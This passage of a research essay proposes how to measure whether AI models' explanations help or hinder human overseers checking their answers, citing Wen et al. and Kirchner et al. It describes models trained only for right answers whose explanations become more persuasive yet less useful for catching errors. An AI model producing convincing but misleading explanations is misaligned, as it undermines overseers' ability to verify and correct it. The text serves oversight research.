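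The trace could still help with verification. A proof that a model writes after settling on an answer is as easy to check as one that led to it. So when a task is easy for the model but hard for the overseer, making the explanation checkable is more promising than relying on the trace to show how the model reached its answer. When the task is hard for the model too, explanations may lose readability first. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for right answers, people's accuracy in checking its solutions fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably.

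### How to tell which effect is stronger

Wen et al. and Kirchner et al. each tested particular rewards on particular models. Developers combine many kinds of training, so finding the net effect would require repeating the same test on successive generations of models. The test would also need a prediction-only group, which neither study had.

When half of the answers are right, the worth of an explanation, *W*, is the average of Δ*a*, the change in the percentage of right answers that overseers accept, and Δ*r*, the change in the percentage of wrong answers they reject. Suppose one model's explanations raise these rates by 12 and 4 points, so that *W* is 8. If its successor's explanations raise acceptance of right answers by 20 points but lower rejection of wrong ones by 14, *W* falls to 3, even though the explanations have become more convincing. A rising *W* would mean that explanations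 were becoming more useful for checking, and a negative *W* would mean that overseers would do better without them.

Researchers would have to use mistakes the models made naturally, on problems with known answers that the overseers could not solve. They should compare *W* on problems that both models got wrong or both got right, as Wen and colleagues did for wrong answers, because a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot regardless of the explanation. They should also report *W* on each model's own answers, because those are the answers overseers face. Sorting the problems by how often the model solves them, and separately by how often people do, would show where any change occurs.

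The hardest part would be finding enough mistakes. Detecting a 10-point difference in Δ*r* between two models would take nearly 800 judgments of wrong answers from each group of overseers, as it would for a 10-point difference in the proposed maze experiment. If a model got 1% of the problems wrong and one person in each group judged each mistake, collecting these judgments would take almost 80,000 problems. Having ten people in each group judge each mistake would cut this to about 8,000, but the result would then rest on only about 80 different mistakes.
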